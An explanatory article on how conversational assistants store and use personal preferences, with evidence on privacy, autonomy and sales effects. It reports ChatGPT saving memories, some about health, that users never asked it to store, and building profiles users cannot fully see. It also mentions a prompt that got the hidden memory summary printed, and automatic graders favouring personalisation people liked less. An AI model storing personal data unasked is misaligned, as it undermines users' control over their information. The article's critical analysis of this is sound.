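# How conversational assistants learn and use personal preferences, and what personalisation costs in privacy and autonomy

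## What it means for an assistant to know a preference

Conversational assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Alexa, are programs that answer and act in ordinary language. Each of these now runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many assistants personalise, which means they change an answer or an action because of something known about the user. Personalisation spares people a lot of explaining, but it depends on a company holding information about them, sometimes information they do not remember giving, and it affects which options they see.

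Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a football shirt, and it offers her the home shirt of her own club in medium. Both details are right. They could have reached the answer in at least six ways:

- She typed them a minute ago, earlier in the same conversation.
- She once entered them in a profile, or in the standing instructions that go along with every chat.
- She mentioned them months ago, while talking about something else.
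- Her shop account shows an order for last season's shirt.
- Her e-mail contains a receipt for one.
- The assistant guessed. She lives in a city with one big club, and plenty of people wear medium.

The answer looks the same in every case, though some of these routes are much less reliable than others. A receipt shows only that somebody paid for something, so the medium shirt could have been a present. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how it links Gemini to a user's e-mail and photos, describes a user whose inbox holds a receipt for heavy metal tickets. Gemini may start suggesting nearby metal concerts, even though the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother.

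An experiment with simulated users suggests that an assistant's answer gives little indication of how the assistant learned about the user. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), language models played the users and talked to assistants with and without memory. Assistants with memory used facts about the user in 40.1% to 80.6% of conversations, depending on the model. Without memory the range was 11.0% to 27.5%, presumably because the simulated user had revealed the facts or the assistant had guessed them. The simulated users seldom asked how the assistant knew something. When memory was on, those played by GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, asked in 9.4% of messages. Those played by OSim-8B asked in 1.0%, no more than without memory. These counts come from a rough search for phrases, and real people may ask more or less often than models do.

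"Preference" here covers more than taste. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, counts as preferences instructions about how to respond, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and background facts that change what is relevant, such as living near San Francisco. So the woman's club and her shirt size both qualify, although the size is really a fact about her body. A preference is stated if she told the assistant or entered it in a form, and inferred if the system concluded it from her orders or a passing remark. She may never have put an inferred preference into words.

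### How a model without memory can appear to remember

By itself, a language model keeps nothing between conversations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Answering a prompt does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so the next call starts with no trace of the last one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the same idea as a probability distribution, pθ(y | x), over possible continuations y of an input text x, where θ stands for the parameters.

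The woman's shirt size is almost certainly not in the model's parameters, θ. Apart from a lucky guess, the answer y can reflect her size only if it appears in the input x. The context window limits the length of that input, and anything outside it has no effect on the answer.

So the assistant relies on ordinary software around the model to remember preferences. That software either stores a note, such as "supports the city club, wears medium", or gets permission to search an account that may contain the same facts. When the user asks for a shirt, the software places the note in the context window, along with the company's general instructions and her new message. The model then writes a continuation that fits all of it. She sees only her own message and the reply. Without the note, a model with the same parameters would have to ask her for the club and size or offer her something generic.

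OpenAI illustrates the difference with two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a shopping checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash units, and recommends a particular trigger. OpenAI picked the example to sell the feature, so it doesn't show how often memory helps this much.

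*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what training left in the model's weights, a lossy compression of the training data. Contextual memory is the text in the current prompt. External memory consists of the logs, profiles and documents that the product keeps outside the model and selectively feeds back in. "Stateless" describes only parametric memory, since the weights do not change while people use the model. A company may later train a new model on old chats, but that is a different process from recalling a user's shirt size. Lin therefore rejects two popular beliefs, that an assistant learns from every chat and that it remembers nothing. Lin recommends asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it, instead of whether the model remembers.

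The programmer Simon Willison encountered external memory by accident when he gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume. As he recounts in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025), the resulting picture had a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting of the photograph and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

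Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that the product kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it into the context of every new chat. Willison had previously assumed that it searched old chats for relevant passages. When given a suitably worded request, the model printed the summary, which included Willison's home town, fondness for pelicans, average message length, and a tally of good and bad "interaction quality". Models can invent details when asked to report their own instructions, but this printout also included the age of the account in weeks and the software version on Willison's phone, which a model seems unlikely to invent.

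A product can also fetch information only when a question seems to call for it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now describes ChatGPT as looking for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response. According to Venkatachary, Gemini 3 has a context window of one million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, roughly four characters long), and a user's e-mails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore has to select what goes into the window, a process it calls "context packing".

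An assistant "knows" a preference when text about it is in the context window as the assistant answers. A company may store a user's shirt size for years without it affecting any reply. If a summary that mentions football is included in every chat, it can affect replies on unrelated subjects.

### From purchase records to linked accounts

Online shops were guessing at preferences long before customers could talk to the software. In 2003 three Amazon researchers, Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York, published the recommendation method the shop had been using for six years. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, the system looked up a list of related items for each of a customer's recent purchases, then recommended items that recurred across the lists. Item B counted as related to item A if buyers of A were more likely to buy B than the average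 customer was. The system made this comparison because counting joint purchases alone would have put popular items, such as Harry Potter books and trash bags, at the top of everyone's recommendations.

Even so, the measure had a flaw that took years to find and fix. People who bought A tended to be heavy buyers, who were more likely to buy B anyway. The customer only shopped, and her "preference" was a statistical estimate that relied on what strangers had bought.

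Voice assistants brought the same purchase records into conversation. In May 2015 Amazon let owners of its Echo speaker reorder goods by speaking to Alexa, which searched the account's previous orders, quoted a price and asked for confirmation. If it found no match, Alexa would begin "I didn't find that in your order history" and propose a recommended product, according to SlashGear's *Amazon Echo Is Finally Becoming Your Shopping Assistant*. The wording was clumsy, but it let the customer tell whether a suggestion came from her own past orders, which many later, smoother answers do not. A year later Amazon widened voice ordering to tens of millions of items to make buying so easy that customers "barely think about it", as Rao (2016) noted in *Alexa Wants You to Buy More Stuff on Amazon*.

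At first, chatbots built on language models had no such records. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and dates the launch to April of that year. Each saved memory was a single note that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to a later update to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), on 10 April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well. Free users got a lighter version that June.

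The change in 2025 mattered more than the launch. Until then, users could read the list of notes and see roughly what information the assistant was using. After the change, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" selected what to keep from old chats. By June 2026, a newer version was replacing the list of notes with a continually updated summary. Caswell (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the profile includes things the user never typed, and that OpenAI admits users cannot see all of it.

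Companies have also changed how they sell memory. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, contrasts OpenAI's first pitch, that memory saves people from repeating information, with Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman's claim in April 2025 that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner objects that a friend who knows you also forgets things and checks in, while a log does neither. That seems right about the older products, although companies now advertise memories that update themselves.

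Google went furthest in using data from people's existing accounts. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, at first as a test version for users in the United States. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a customer in line at a tyre shop asking Gemini for the family minivan's tyre size. In May 2026 Amazon merged its shopping chatbot Rufus, which more than 300 million customers had used the year before, with Alexa. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported that Amazon wants shopping conversations to follow customers from one device to the next.

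By September 2026, memory was close to standard. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, checked the makers' help pages that month and found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all had some form of memory and some way to connect outside accounts. The details vary by plan and country. Notebookcheck's *AI that remembers* noted in July that Google was withholding Gemini's deep access to personal accounts from users in the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

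### Two costs, and what disclosure means

Personalisation reduces privacy when information is stored or sent somewhere the user would not expect. If the woman typed her size a minute ago, she loses hardly any privacy. If the assistant found the size on a receipt in her inbox, a different company is using a shop's message to her for its own shopping advice, and she may not have had that in mind when she linked the account. This is a loss of privacy even if nobody misuses the information.

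Users often misunderstand how long an assistant remembers what they tell it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, found that a substantial group of participants thought memory ends with the chat window. One said it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues", and some users open a new chat to start afresh. Interviews cannot establish how common this belief is in general, but people who hold it would not expect a preference they mentioned in one chat to resurface in another months later.

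If we define a loss of privacy by what a user expects, then a user who has come to expect companies to know everything loses no privacy, however much they collect. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity avoids this problem by judging a flow of information against the norms of the setting in which the person shared it, whatever she has come to expect.

A user loses autonomy when she becomes less able to form and act on her own choices. An assistant can influence her without causing that loss. If the woman wanted her club's shirt in medium, the assistant arguably served her choice by getting her there faster. But she might have wanted a shirt for her daughter, or a national team's shirt for the summer, or she might not have decided yet. If a single confident suggestion settles the matter before she has considered any of that, and she doesn't know it was based on an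 old order, she has lost some autonomy, even if she likes the shirt.

Willison's experience shows why it matters whether the influence is visible. Willison easily spotted the unwanted sign and removed it by telling the model to "ditch the sign". The influence was harder to notice when Willison asked a ChatGPT model to work out where a photograph was taken. Willison then realised that the model had information from earlier chats about where Willison lived, and had to run the whole experiment again. Someone who knew less about these systems would probably have been impressed by the model's ability to recognise landscapes.

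Personalisation can reduce autonomy without intruding on privacy, and vice versa. A shop's assistant that uses only what the woman typed today could still steer her towards the shirt with the highest profit margin. Another assistant could read her inbox, take only her size from it, and show her every club's shirts in medium. That would not influence her choice of club, but she might well object to this use of her mail.

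In relation to privacy and autonomy, disclosure means telling the user what the assistant knows, where that information came from, and that it shaped this answer. For the shirt, one sentence would be enough: "I'm showing your club's shirt in medium because you ordered one last August." The user can then object that the order was for her sister. A settings page that lists her club and size falls short because it does not connect either fact to the suggestion. The label "Picked for you" also falls short because it shows that the suggestion is personalised but gives her nothing to check.

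Existing products do part of this. Willison had to ask for an explanation of the sign, and the answer did not identify the conversation in which Half Moon Bay had come up. ChatGPT can now list "Sources" under an answer, with links to past chats, saved memories or e-mails that contributed to it, although OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response.

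## Deciding whether to personalise: what users gain and what they accept

An assistant that already knows the woman's club and shirt size can save her a question or two. Its developer has to decide whether that saving justifies keeping the two facts. Companies that sell memory for assistants argue that it does, because users stop repeating themselves and reach a good choice sooner, and the assistant respects limits such as their diet or the equipment they own.

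Amazon makes this case for Rufus, the shopping chatbot it has since merged with Alexa. A customer who once mentioned two sports-loving sons, aged five and eight, can ask for holiday gifts and get sports books and clothes suited to their ages. A customer with a golden retriever who asks about a robot vacuum cleaner learns how it handles pet hair. Either customer could have typed the missing detail in a few words, so the better argument for memory is that people make many such requests and that the dog's owner might not have thought to mention the dog.

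### OpenAI's goals for memory and its scores

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory against three goals. The user should have to tell ChatGPT something only once. ChatGPT should then act on her preferences and constraints, so that a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian dishes. The stored information should also stay current. In OpenAI's example of a failure, a user who is home in California after a trip to Singapore asks for take-out that is still open and gets a list of 24-hour restaurants in Singapore.

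OpenAI tests each goal by giving ChatGPT prompts whose right answer depends on earlier conversations. It compared the saved notes of 2024, the 2025 mix of notes and "dreaming", and the system it released in June 2026.

| What OpenAI tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

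Most of these scores come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, and the 2025 score for preferences comes from Aesop Academy (2026). The 9.4% is the least reliable number. Its source, AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026), also says that OpenAI published no 2025 score for staying current, but The Decoder reports one.

ChatGPT has clearly become better at using what it has stored about users, but in 2026 it still failed about one recall test in six and more than a quarter of the preference tests. Forgetting an allergy matters more than forgetting a football club, particularly if the user has stopped mentioning the allergy because she expects ChatGPT to remember it. The scores also don't show whether people liked the answers better. A test in which every prompt needs a remembered fact won't detect over-personalisation, where an assistant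 brings up facts nobody needed.

### Why Amazon's 60% figure proves little

In autumn 2025 Amazon announced that customers who used Rufus while shopping were over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. Fortune (2025) reported that the comparison was with customers who did not use the assistant, and that chief executive Andy Jassy expected Rufus to add more than $10 billion a year in sales. Amazon later raised its estimate to nearly $12 billion, according to PPC Land.

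The 60% difference could arise even if the assistant had no effect, because people who are about to buy have more reason to ask questions. Suppose that ready buyers complete a purchase on half of their trips and casual browsers on a tenth, whether or not they use the assistant. If ready buyers make 55% of the trips with the assistant and 25% of the trips without it, then 32% of the assisted trips end in a purchase, against 20% of the others, which is a 60% difference.

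More generally, the gap between users and non-users equals the assistant's effect on its users plus whatever gap would exist without it. In the example the effect is zero, so all 12 percentage points would exist without the assistant. Amazon's figure doesn't separate the two.

Some evidence suggests that people who use shopping assistants already differ from other shoppers before they try one. Sensor Tower, a market data firm, found that Rufus users were 2.74 times as likely to make a purchase, and interpreted this as a sign that they already intended to buy. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, examined 31 million users of Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform. The 6% who had tried its assistant spent 797 minutes logged in, against 355 for everyone else, and ran 150 searches against 67. Given one person who had tried the assistant and one who had not,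 a statistical model could tell which was which 96% of the time from how heavily each used the platform, but about 64% of the time from demographic details alone. Yan and colleagues caution that heavy users also see the assistant's button more often, which may partly explain why they try it.

Comparing shoppers with themselves removes some of this problem. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people from their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants to twenty online shops. Within a day of an answer that named a specific product, shoppers visited that product's page 2.07 times per 100 answers, compared with 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. An assistant's suggestion evidently affects what people look at, although some may have had the product in mind before they asked. The data cover visits but not purchases, and Iannelli and Ai note that the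 real test would be to randomise which of several suitable products the assistant names.

Even a proven increase in sales would not show that customers benefited. The woman might buy a shirt sooner and like it less. Amazon's figure also covers the whole assistant, including answers to questions such as whether a blender crushes ice, so a builder can't use it to work out how much the customer's stored preferences added.

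### A comparison that would show a benefit

Suppose a shop recruits several thousand willing customers and gives them all the same assistant, with the same products and prices. The assistant may use remembered preferences for a random half of the customers but has to ask the rest for theirs. People who were about to buy anyway end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so any large difference between the groups later comes from the assistant's memory.

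The shop would then record how many purchases each group returns, how long people take to choose (including time spent correcting wrong guesses), and whether they would buy the same thing again a month later. It should keep counting customers who switch memory off in their original group, because otherwise that group's results would leave out people who dislike the feature.

Clothing sizes would suit such a trial because customers usually return clothes that don't fit. Amazon makes billions of personalised size recommendations a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the clothes fitted.

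*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design for shopping. In September and October 2023, a large online retailer randomly divided 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. Two thirds got a chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that no help was available. Since everyone had asked for help, the two groups should have been equally keen to buy. The chatbot raised the share who bought by 21.7%, from about 6.0% to 7.3%, and raised spending by 16.3%. Customers did not return more of what they bought, and there was weak evidence of better ratings.

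That is good evidence that answering people's questions helps them buy, but much weaker evidence about personalisation, because the trial compared having a chatbot with having no help at all. In further tests the chatbot did about as well as human staff. Fang and colleagues also warn that higher sales could reflect distorted choices, and that product returns understate dissatisfaction when sending something back is inconvenient.

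Another of the retailer's trials was closer to personalisation. It replaced roughly 2,000 standard marketing messages with nearly 2.7 million AI-written variants, although only about 40% of the customers in the treatment group received one. The share of customers who bought rose by 3.0% and returns fell by 11.4%, while the change in spending was too small to distinguish from chance. These messages were advertisements, though, and the variants may have worked because they were better written rather than because they were personalised.

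*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) had 40 people talk to Luke, a diary companion, over four months and randomly assigned each session one of seven memory settings. The smallest gave the model a summary of earlier conversations, and the largest added every earlier turn, for 22 times as much text. Accuracy on standard recall questions rose from 19.7% to 70.1%, but users' satisfaction hardly changed. No setting differed from the summary alone by as much as 0.06 standard deviations of a user's own ratings.

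Every setting included the summary, so we can't tell from the trial whether memory as such is useful. Memory also came up in only about 3.5% of sessions, which may be too few for recall to affect average ratings. In 48 sessions where users referred back to something, their satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher if Luke picked up the reference. With the full record available, Luke did so only 22.2% of the time. Sumida and colleagues also found signs that people were less satisfied when they had to repeat old context, which supports the makers' claim about repetition.

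In another experiment, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries and said which they preferred. The same model wrote both answers, one with notes about the participant and one without. Participants preferred the answer with notes in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest about equal. When instructions pushed the model to bring in personal context wherever it could, participants preferred the answer with notes in only 34.6% of comparisons and the one without in 49.3%. When instructions told the model to use the notes only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, participants slightly preferred the answer with notes, 43.3% to 40.6%.

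The researchers picked the queries where memory changed the answer most, so these shares don't describe everyday use. People's judgments were also unsteady. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time. The results depended heavily on the model. Under ordinary instructions, memory won 48.1% to 36.5% with Claude Opus 5 and lost 30.7% to 59.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

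Automatic graders, the models that companies often use to score answers in place of people, chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the participants did. This is the most worrying finding, because a company that tunes its assistant with such graders could raise its scores while giving people answers they like less.

None of these experiments measured regret or compared purchases made with and without remembered preferences. So far, there is decent evidence that a shopping assistant can help, but only mixed evidence that remembering the customer's preferences makes it better.

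### What users think happens to their information

Users hand over information in exchange for these uncertain gains, and many have only a rough idea of what happens to it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* draws on interviews, mainly about ChatGPT, with 18 people in China, most of them young students.

The belief that memory ends with the chat was one of four ideas participants had about how memory works. Some thought their chats became part of the model's training data, and one worried about this happening "from the very beginning". Others, often with some technical background, thought the system summarised conversations and stored the important points, which is fairly close to how ChatGPT works. Many admitted that they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used memory. Another participant had switched it on without opening its management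 page.

People who wrongly think the assistant forgets everything may tell it too much, while those who wrongly think every remark goes into training may withhold harmless details that would have helped.

Participants liked not having to re-enter the background to a long assignment. Some wanted a companion that knew them, and this wish often outweighed their worries about privacy. Participants' worries included scam calls, leaks of unpublished research, and profiles pieced together from harmless details. One doubted that deleting a memory in the app would remove it from the company's database.

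Many interviewees took precautions, such as leaving out bank details and political views, erasing names before pasting text, or refusing to use memory at all. The interviews show that people can use an assistant and still keep some subjects from it, though older or less educated users may behave differently.

### Why people share what they say they want to protect

The privacy paradox is researchers' term for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. A small survey for *REMORA* (2026), a proposed voice assistant that remembers conversations, shows the pattern. Of 50 respondents, 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy, yet 32 answered yes or maybe when asked about an assistant that would listen with their consent, so at least 28 were both concerned and open to the idea. However, "maybe" is not a commitment, and it is easier to agree to such an assistant in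 a survey than to live with one.

One explanation is that people rationally weigh the help against the risk and decide that the help is worth more. The interview study describes its participants this way, and their precautions support that reading, since they shared their coding style with the assistant but withheld their bank details. But people can only weigh risks they know about, so the participant who never opened the memory page could hardly have made this calculation.

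Others attribute the paradox to ignorance. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), citing earlier research, says that most users wrongly assume the sensitive information they share stays within one chat session. If this misunderstanding is the main cause, giving users clear information should change what they share.

Information alone will change little if people are resigned, because they already suspect the worst and see no way to avoid it. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper found that more than half of the American adults they surveyed wanted control over what marketers learned about them and had come to accept that they had little. A study of older adults and voice assistants, *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), likewise found that most participants felt resigned, partly because they lacked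 reasonable ways to protect themselves. Even thinking the matter through was hard work, and one participant needed a second call to finish the cards, although they covered only a small part of the possible information flows.

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that there is no paradox, because people's behaviour reflects decisions about particular risks in particular settings, while surveys measure how much they value privacy in general. The woman who gives a shop her shirt size has judged that this shop is unlikely to harm her with it. Her choice doesn't show how much she values privacy, just as taking the motorway doesn't show that a driver cares little about safety. Solove adds that managing one's privacy with every company is an endless task, so people's failure to do it is poor evidence that they don't care.

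Solove's argument fits assistant memory well. The user judges each remark by itself, on the day she makes it, while the company can combine hundreds of remarks over several years. His argument doesn't rule out a fair exchange. Some people understand what the assistant keeps and are glad to have the feature. Others don't know what it keeps, or have given up trying to control it, and a count of users who leave memory switched on doesn't distinguish between these groups. A builder who wants to tell them apart will need to explain the feature, offer a version of the assistant that works without it, and see who turns memory off.

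### Whether "trade-off" is the right word

People often describe the choice to personalise as a trade-off between privacy and personalisation, which implies that more help requires more data and that the user has agreed to the loss of privacy.

Some help requires very little personal data. If the woman enters her shirt size once, the assistant does not need to search her inbox for it. In the diary trial, users were as satisfied with a summary as with the full record. In Fang and colleagues' retail trials, newer and less active customers gained most, and the retailer presumably knew least about them.

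Some personal data does not improve an assistant's decisions, or makes them worse. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested whether personalising language models' decisions on permission requests would bring them closer to users' own. Agreement with users rose by an average of only 4.0 percentage points for one model and 2.6 for another. It rose by as much as 55 points for some people but fell by as much as 33 for others. Personalising for everyone would have meant collecting information from people who then got worse decisions.

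Sharing less data can mean getting less help. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT plans a few free days in Singapore for a user who photographs wildlife, needs strong air conditioning to sleep and dislikes cramped restaurants. Without memory, the user would have to write a paragraph to get the same plan, and would probably leave something out. ChatGPT also has to keep track of when the trip ends so that it stops recommending Singapore restaurants afterwards.

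By not collecting data the product doesn't need, a builder can protect privacy without making the answers worse, and technical methods can reduce the amount of data further. The trade-off between privacy and answer quality begins only once the product has stopped collecting unneeded data.

Whether users have agreed to what they give up is a separate question. People who share because they see no alternative, or because they think the assistant will forget, haven't agreed to a trade in the ordinary sense. In the shirt example, real agreement would be easy to get. The assistant can ask for the woman's size and offer to remember it. If she declines, it has to ask her again next season.

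## Where the information comes from: stated input, earlier conversations, purchases and connected accounts

When an assistant asks a user for her shirt size, it gets a dependable answer, and she knows what it has learned. It can instead draw on her earlier conversations, orders or email, but then it has to infer more, and she is less likely to know what it has concluded about her.

### What users enter themselves

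ChatGPT users can write custom instructions saying what it should know about them and how it should respond. They can also make a request during a conversation, such as "remember that I'm vegetarian", and ChatGPT will write a saved memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends this for anything ChatGPT should always remember, because it keeps saved memories until the user deletes them but does not retain every detail of past chats.

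Shops tend to use forms. In April 2026 Amazon began adding a box labelled "Tell us about you" to Rufus. PPC Land (2026), working from a consultant's screenshots, reported that Amazon asks shoppers to describe their style, hobbies and interests, or the family and pets they shop for. The box has no menus or categories, so a language model has to work out which products suit a customer who writes "I have three kids and a small apartment". Amazon uses the answers in Rufus, Alexa and its wider shop. In the consultant's example, a search for storage bins shows this customer different products from those shown to someone who runs a minimalist home office.

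Information that users enter is usually accurate when they enter it, though voice assistants sometimes mishear. In an example from Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a customer asks for the weather in Austin and Alexa hears "Boston". The main weakness of stated preferences is that they become outdated. Candeias, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Tailor*, describe a size recommender for the luxury fashion site Farfetch and point out that answers to a questionnaire about height, weight and body shape need updating as people change. Some customers also find such questions intrusive. Developers can store the date with each answer and ask again later, sooner for a child's shoe size than for a favourite football club.

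A profile form may also contain entries that the user never typed. Next to the box on its form, Amazon tells shoppers that it will save further "helpful information" as they shop or chat. The shopping app Shop lets a user enter sizes for herself and others she buys for, and may add entries from her order history. A user who finds "medium" in such a profile a year later can't be sure whether she entered it herself.

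Imported memories make it even harder to tell what a user said from what an assistant inferred. According to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, a user who switches to Gemini can copy a prompt into her old assistant and paste the summary it produces into Gemini. She supplied the text, but another company's model wrote it, possibly from guesses. Unless Gemini labels these entries as imported, an old mistake could pass for something she said.

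### Notes and summaries from earlier conversations

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT writes saved memories during a conversation. The model can call on separate software tools, for example to draw a picture or search a file, and one tool, named "bio", adds, changes and deletes notes about the user. If the woman mentions that she wears medium, the model can send the tool a line such as "User wears a medium shirt" without her asking. In one example, a user writes "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves it.

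Background synthesis, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", processes conversations afterwards, so it can pick up details that never prompted a note. It can also update entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A saved memory would keep describing the trip as a plan until somebody changed it, and OpenAI says outdated memories were one of the problems that led it to build the new system.

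The drawback of a synthesised summary is that it can change without the user doing anything, whereas a saved memory should have the same wording in June as it did in March. A single line in the summary may also combine remarks from several chats, which makes a mistake harder to trace.

Many users have these features without having chosen them. BGR reports that ChatGPT's memory is on by default everywhere except the European Union. Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default when it brought the feature to the United Kingdom. OpenAI leaves its improved memory off in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in workspaces for regulated industries until an administrator makes it available. OpenAI seems to leave memory off by default where the law is strict, although people may well tell ChatGPT about an illness from a personal account too.

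### What 2,050 ChatGPT memories contained

The best evidence on what assistants save about their users comes from a study by Dash and colleagues of 80 regular ChatGPT users, recruited through Prolific, a site for research participants. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The participants used their right under the GDPR, the European data protection law, to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, which they donated to the researchers. The files of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 saved memories, and the researchers traced each one to the message that triggered it. In conversations that produced any memories, roughly one message in eleven triggered one.

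Users had seldom asked ChatGPT to store these memories. Dash and colleagues searched the messages that triggered them for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%.

The true share of unrequested memories may be somewhat lower, because a trigger-word search misses requests phrased differently, such as "keep in mind that I don't eat meat". Dash and colleagues list only English terms, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. Even so, requests would have to be many times more common than the search found to account for most of the memories.

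A user who mentions in passing that she is vegetarian has stated a preference without asking ChatGPT to save it, and she may not notice that it did. The 96% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT guessed what it saved.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the text of each memory against the GDPR's definitions. It flagged personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information about an identifiable person, in 28% of them. The most common items were names and details of economic, social or cultural identity. Only 7% of the memories contained special-category data, most often about health. Some press accounts, and one passage by Dash and colleagues, call the whole 28% sensitive, but that figure includes details as ordinary as a first name.

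These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information without being asked. The 7% comes to about 143 special-category memories, so even if all 84 detected requests had concerned such data, about 59 memories would remain that no user had visibly asked ChatGPT to store. Mislabelling and missed requests could explain some of these. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one special-category memory.

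The researchers classed 52% of the memories as having psychological content, meaning that they mentioned a mental state such as an emotion, a belief or an intention. In 73% of these, the mental state was a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. So about 38% of all memories recorded something the user liked or wanted, which is what a memory for preferences is supposed to hold. About 7% of all memories mentioned emotions. Some of the examples are intimate, though, including one that describes a user as lonely despite having friends and family.

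Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what the user had said, but 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. The average overlap was 47% with the triggering message alone and 63% with the conversation up to that point. A long history will contain many of the same words by chance. The histories also included earlier memories, so ChatGPT's own wording could count as support for what it wrote later.

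In a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logically inferred, and found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. The researchers checked 50 ratings by hand and agreed with about 94% of them. The real share of memories with weak or no support may be below 9%, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. For example, it found no support for one user's name, which had probably come from an uploaded document.

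Other mistakes were genuine. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a fair guess, but the participant could have been making a playlist for a friend. Once saved, the guess looks the same as a fact the user supplied.

The participants were heavy users, mostly men, and nearly all from the United States and Europe. The study covers only saved memories, so its percentages don't apply to background synthesis, which draws on far more of what people write. Dash and colleagues tried to estimate what broader note-taking would collect by having other models imitate ChatGPT's note-taking on thousands more messages. Up to 35% of the resulting notes contained personal data, but the researchers had already removed messages without personal data, which probably made that share too high.

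### Orders, browsing and talk in one shopping profile

When Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa in May 2026, it connected Rufus's records of customers' shopping with Alexa's records of what they said to their speakers at home. The combined assistant, Alexa for Shopping, uses both, and Amazon says that conversations and preferences "flow in both directions". In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, about detergent for a Bosch dishwasher. When the customer later types an error code into the shop's search bar, the assistant identifies the make of dishwasher from the earlier conversation.

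Amazon assembles the profile from orders, searches, product reviews, saved lists and conversations. Some entries record what the customer said, such as the name of a cat. Amazon infers others from behaviour, so a customer who regularly buys non-dairy milk may see other non-dairy groceries. Amazon had built much of this into Rufus in November 2025 under the name "account memory", and planned to extend it to what customers read, watch and listen to on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible. Alexa can also draw on music, calendars and e-mails that a customer has shared.

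Amazon released Alexa for Shopping to every signed-in customer in the United States, and its launch announcement doesn't mention an opt-in step. Most people know that a shop keeps their orders, but fewer may expect a conversation with Alexa in the kitchen to affect their search results the next day. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* tells customers who don't want Amazon to use sensitive information not to share it with Alexa, which helps only those who realise that Alexa remembers what they say.

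The argument for using orders is that they record what people did. Amazon counts details from a customer's shopping history among the most useful it has, because they "come directly from your choices". A person may describe herself as a keen runner but never buy running shoes. Orders also take no extra effort for her to provide, and they stay more current than a form she filled in years ago.

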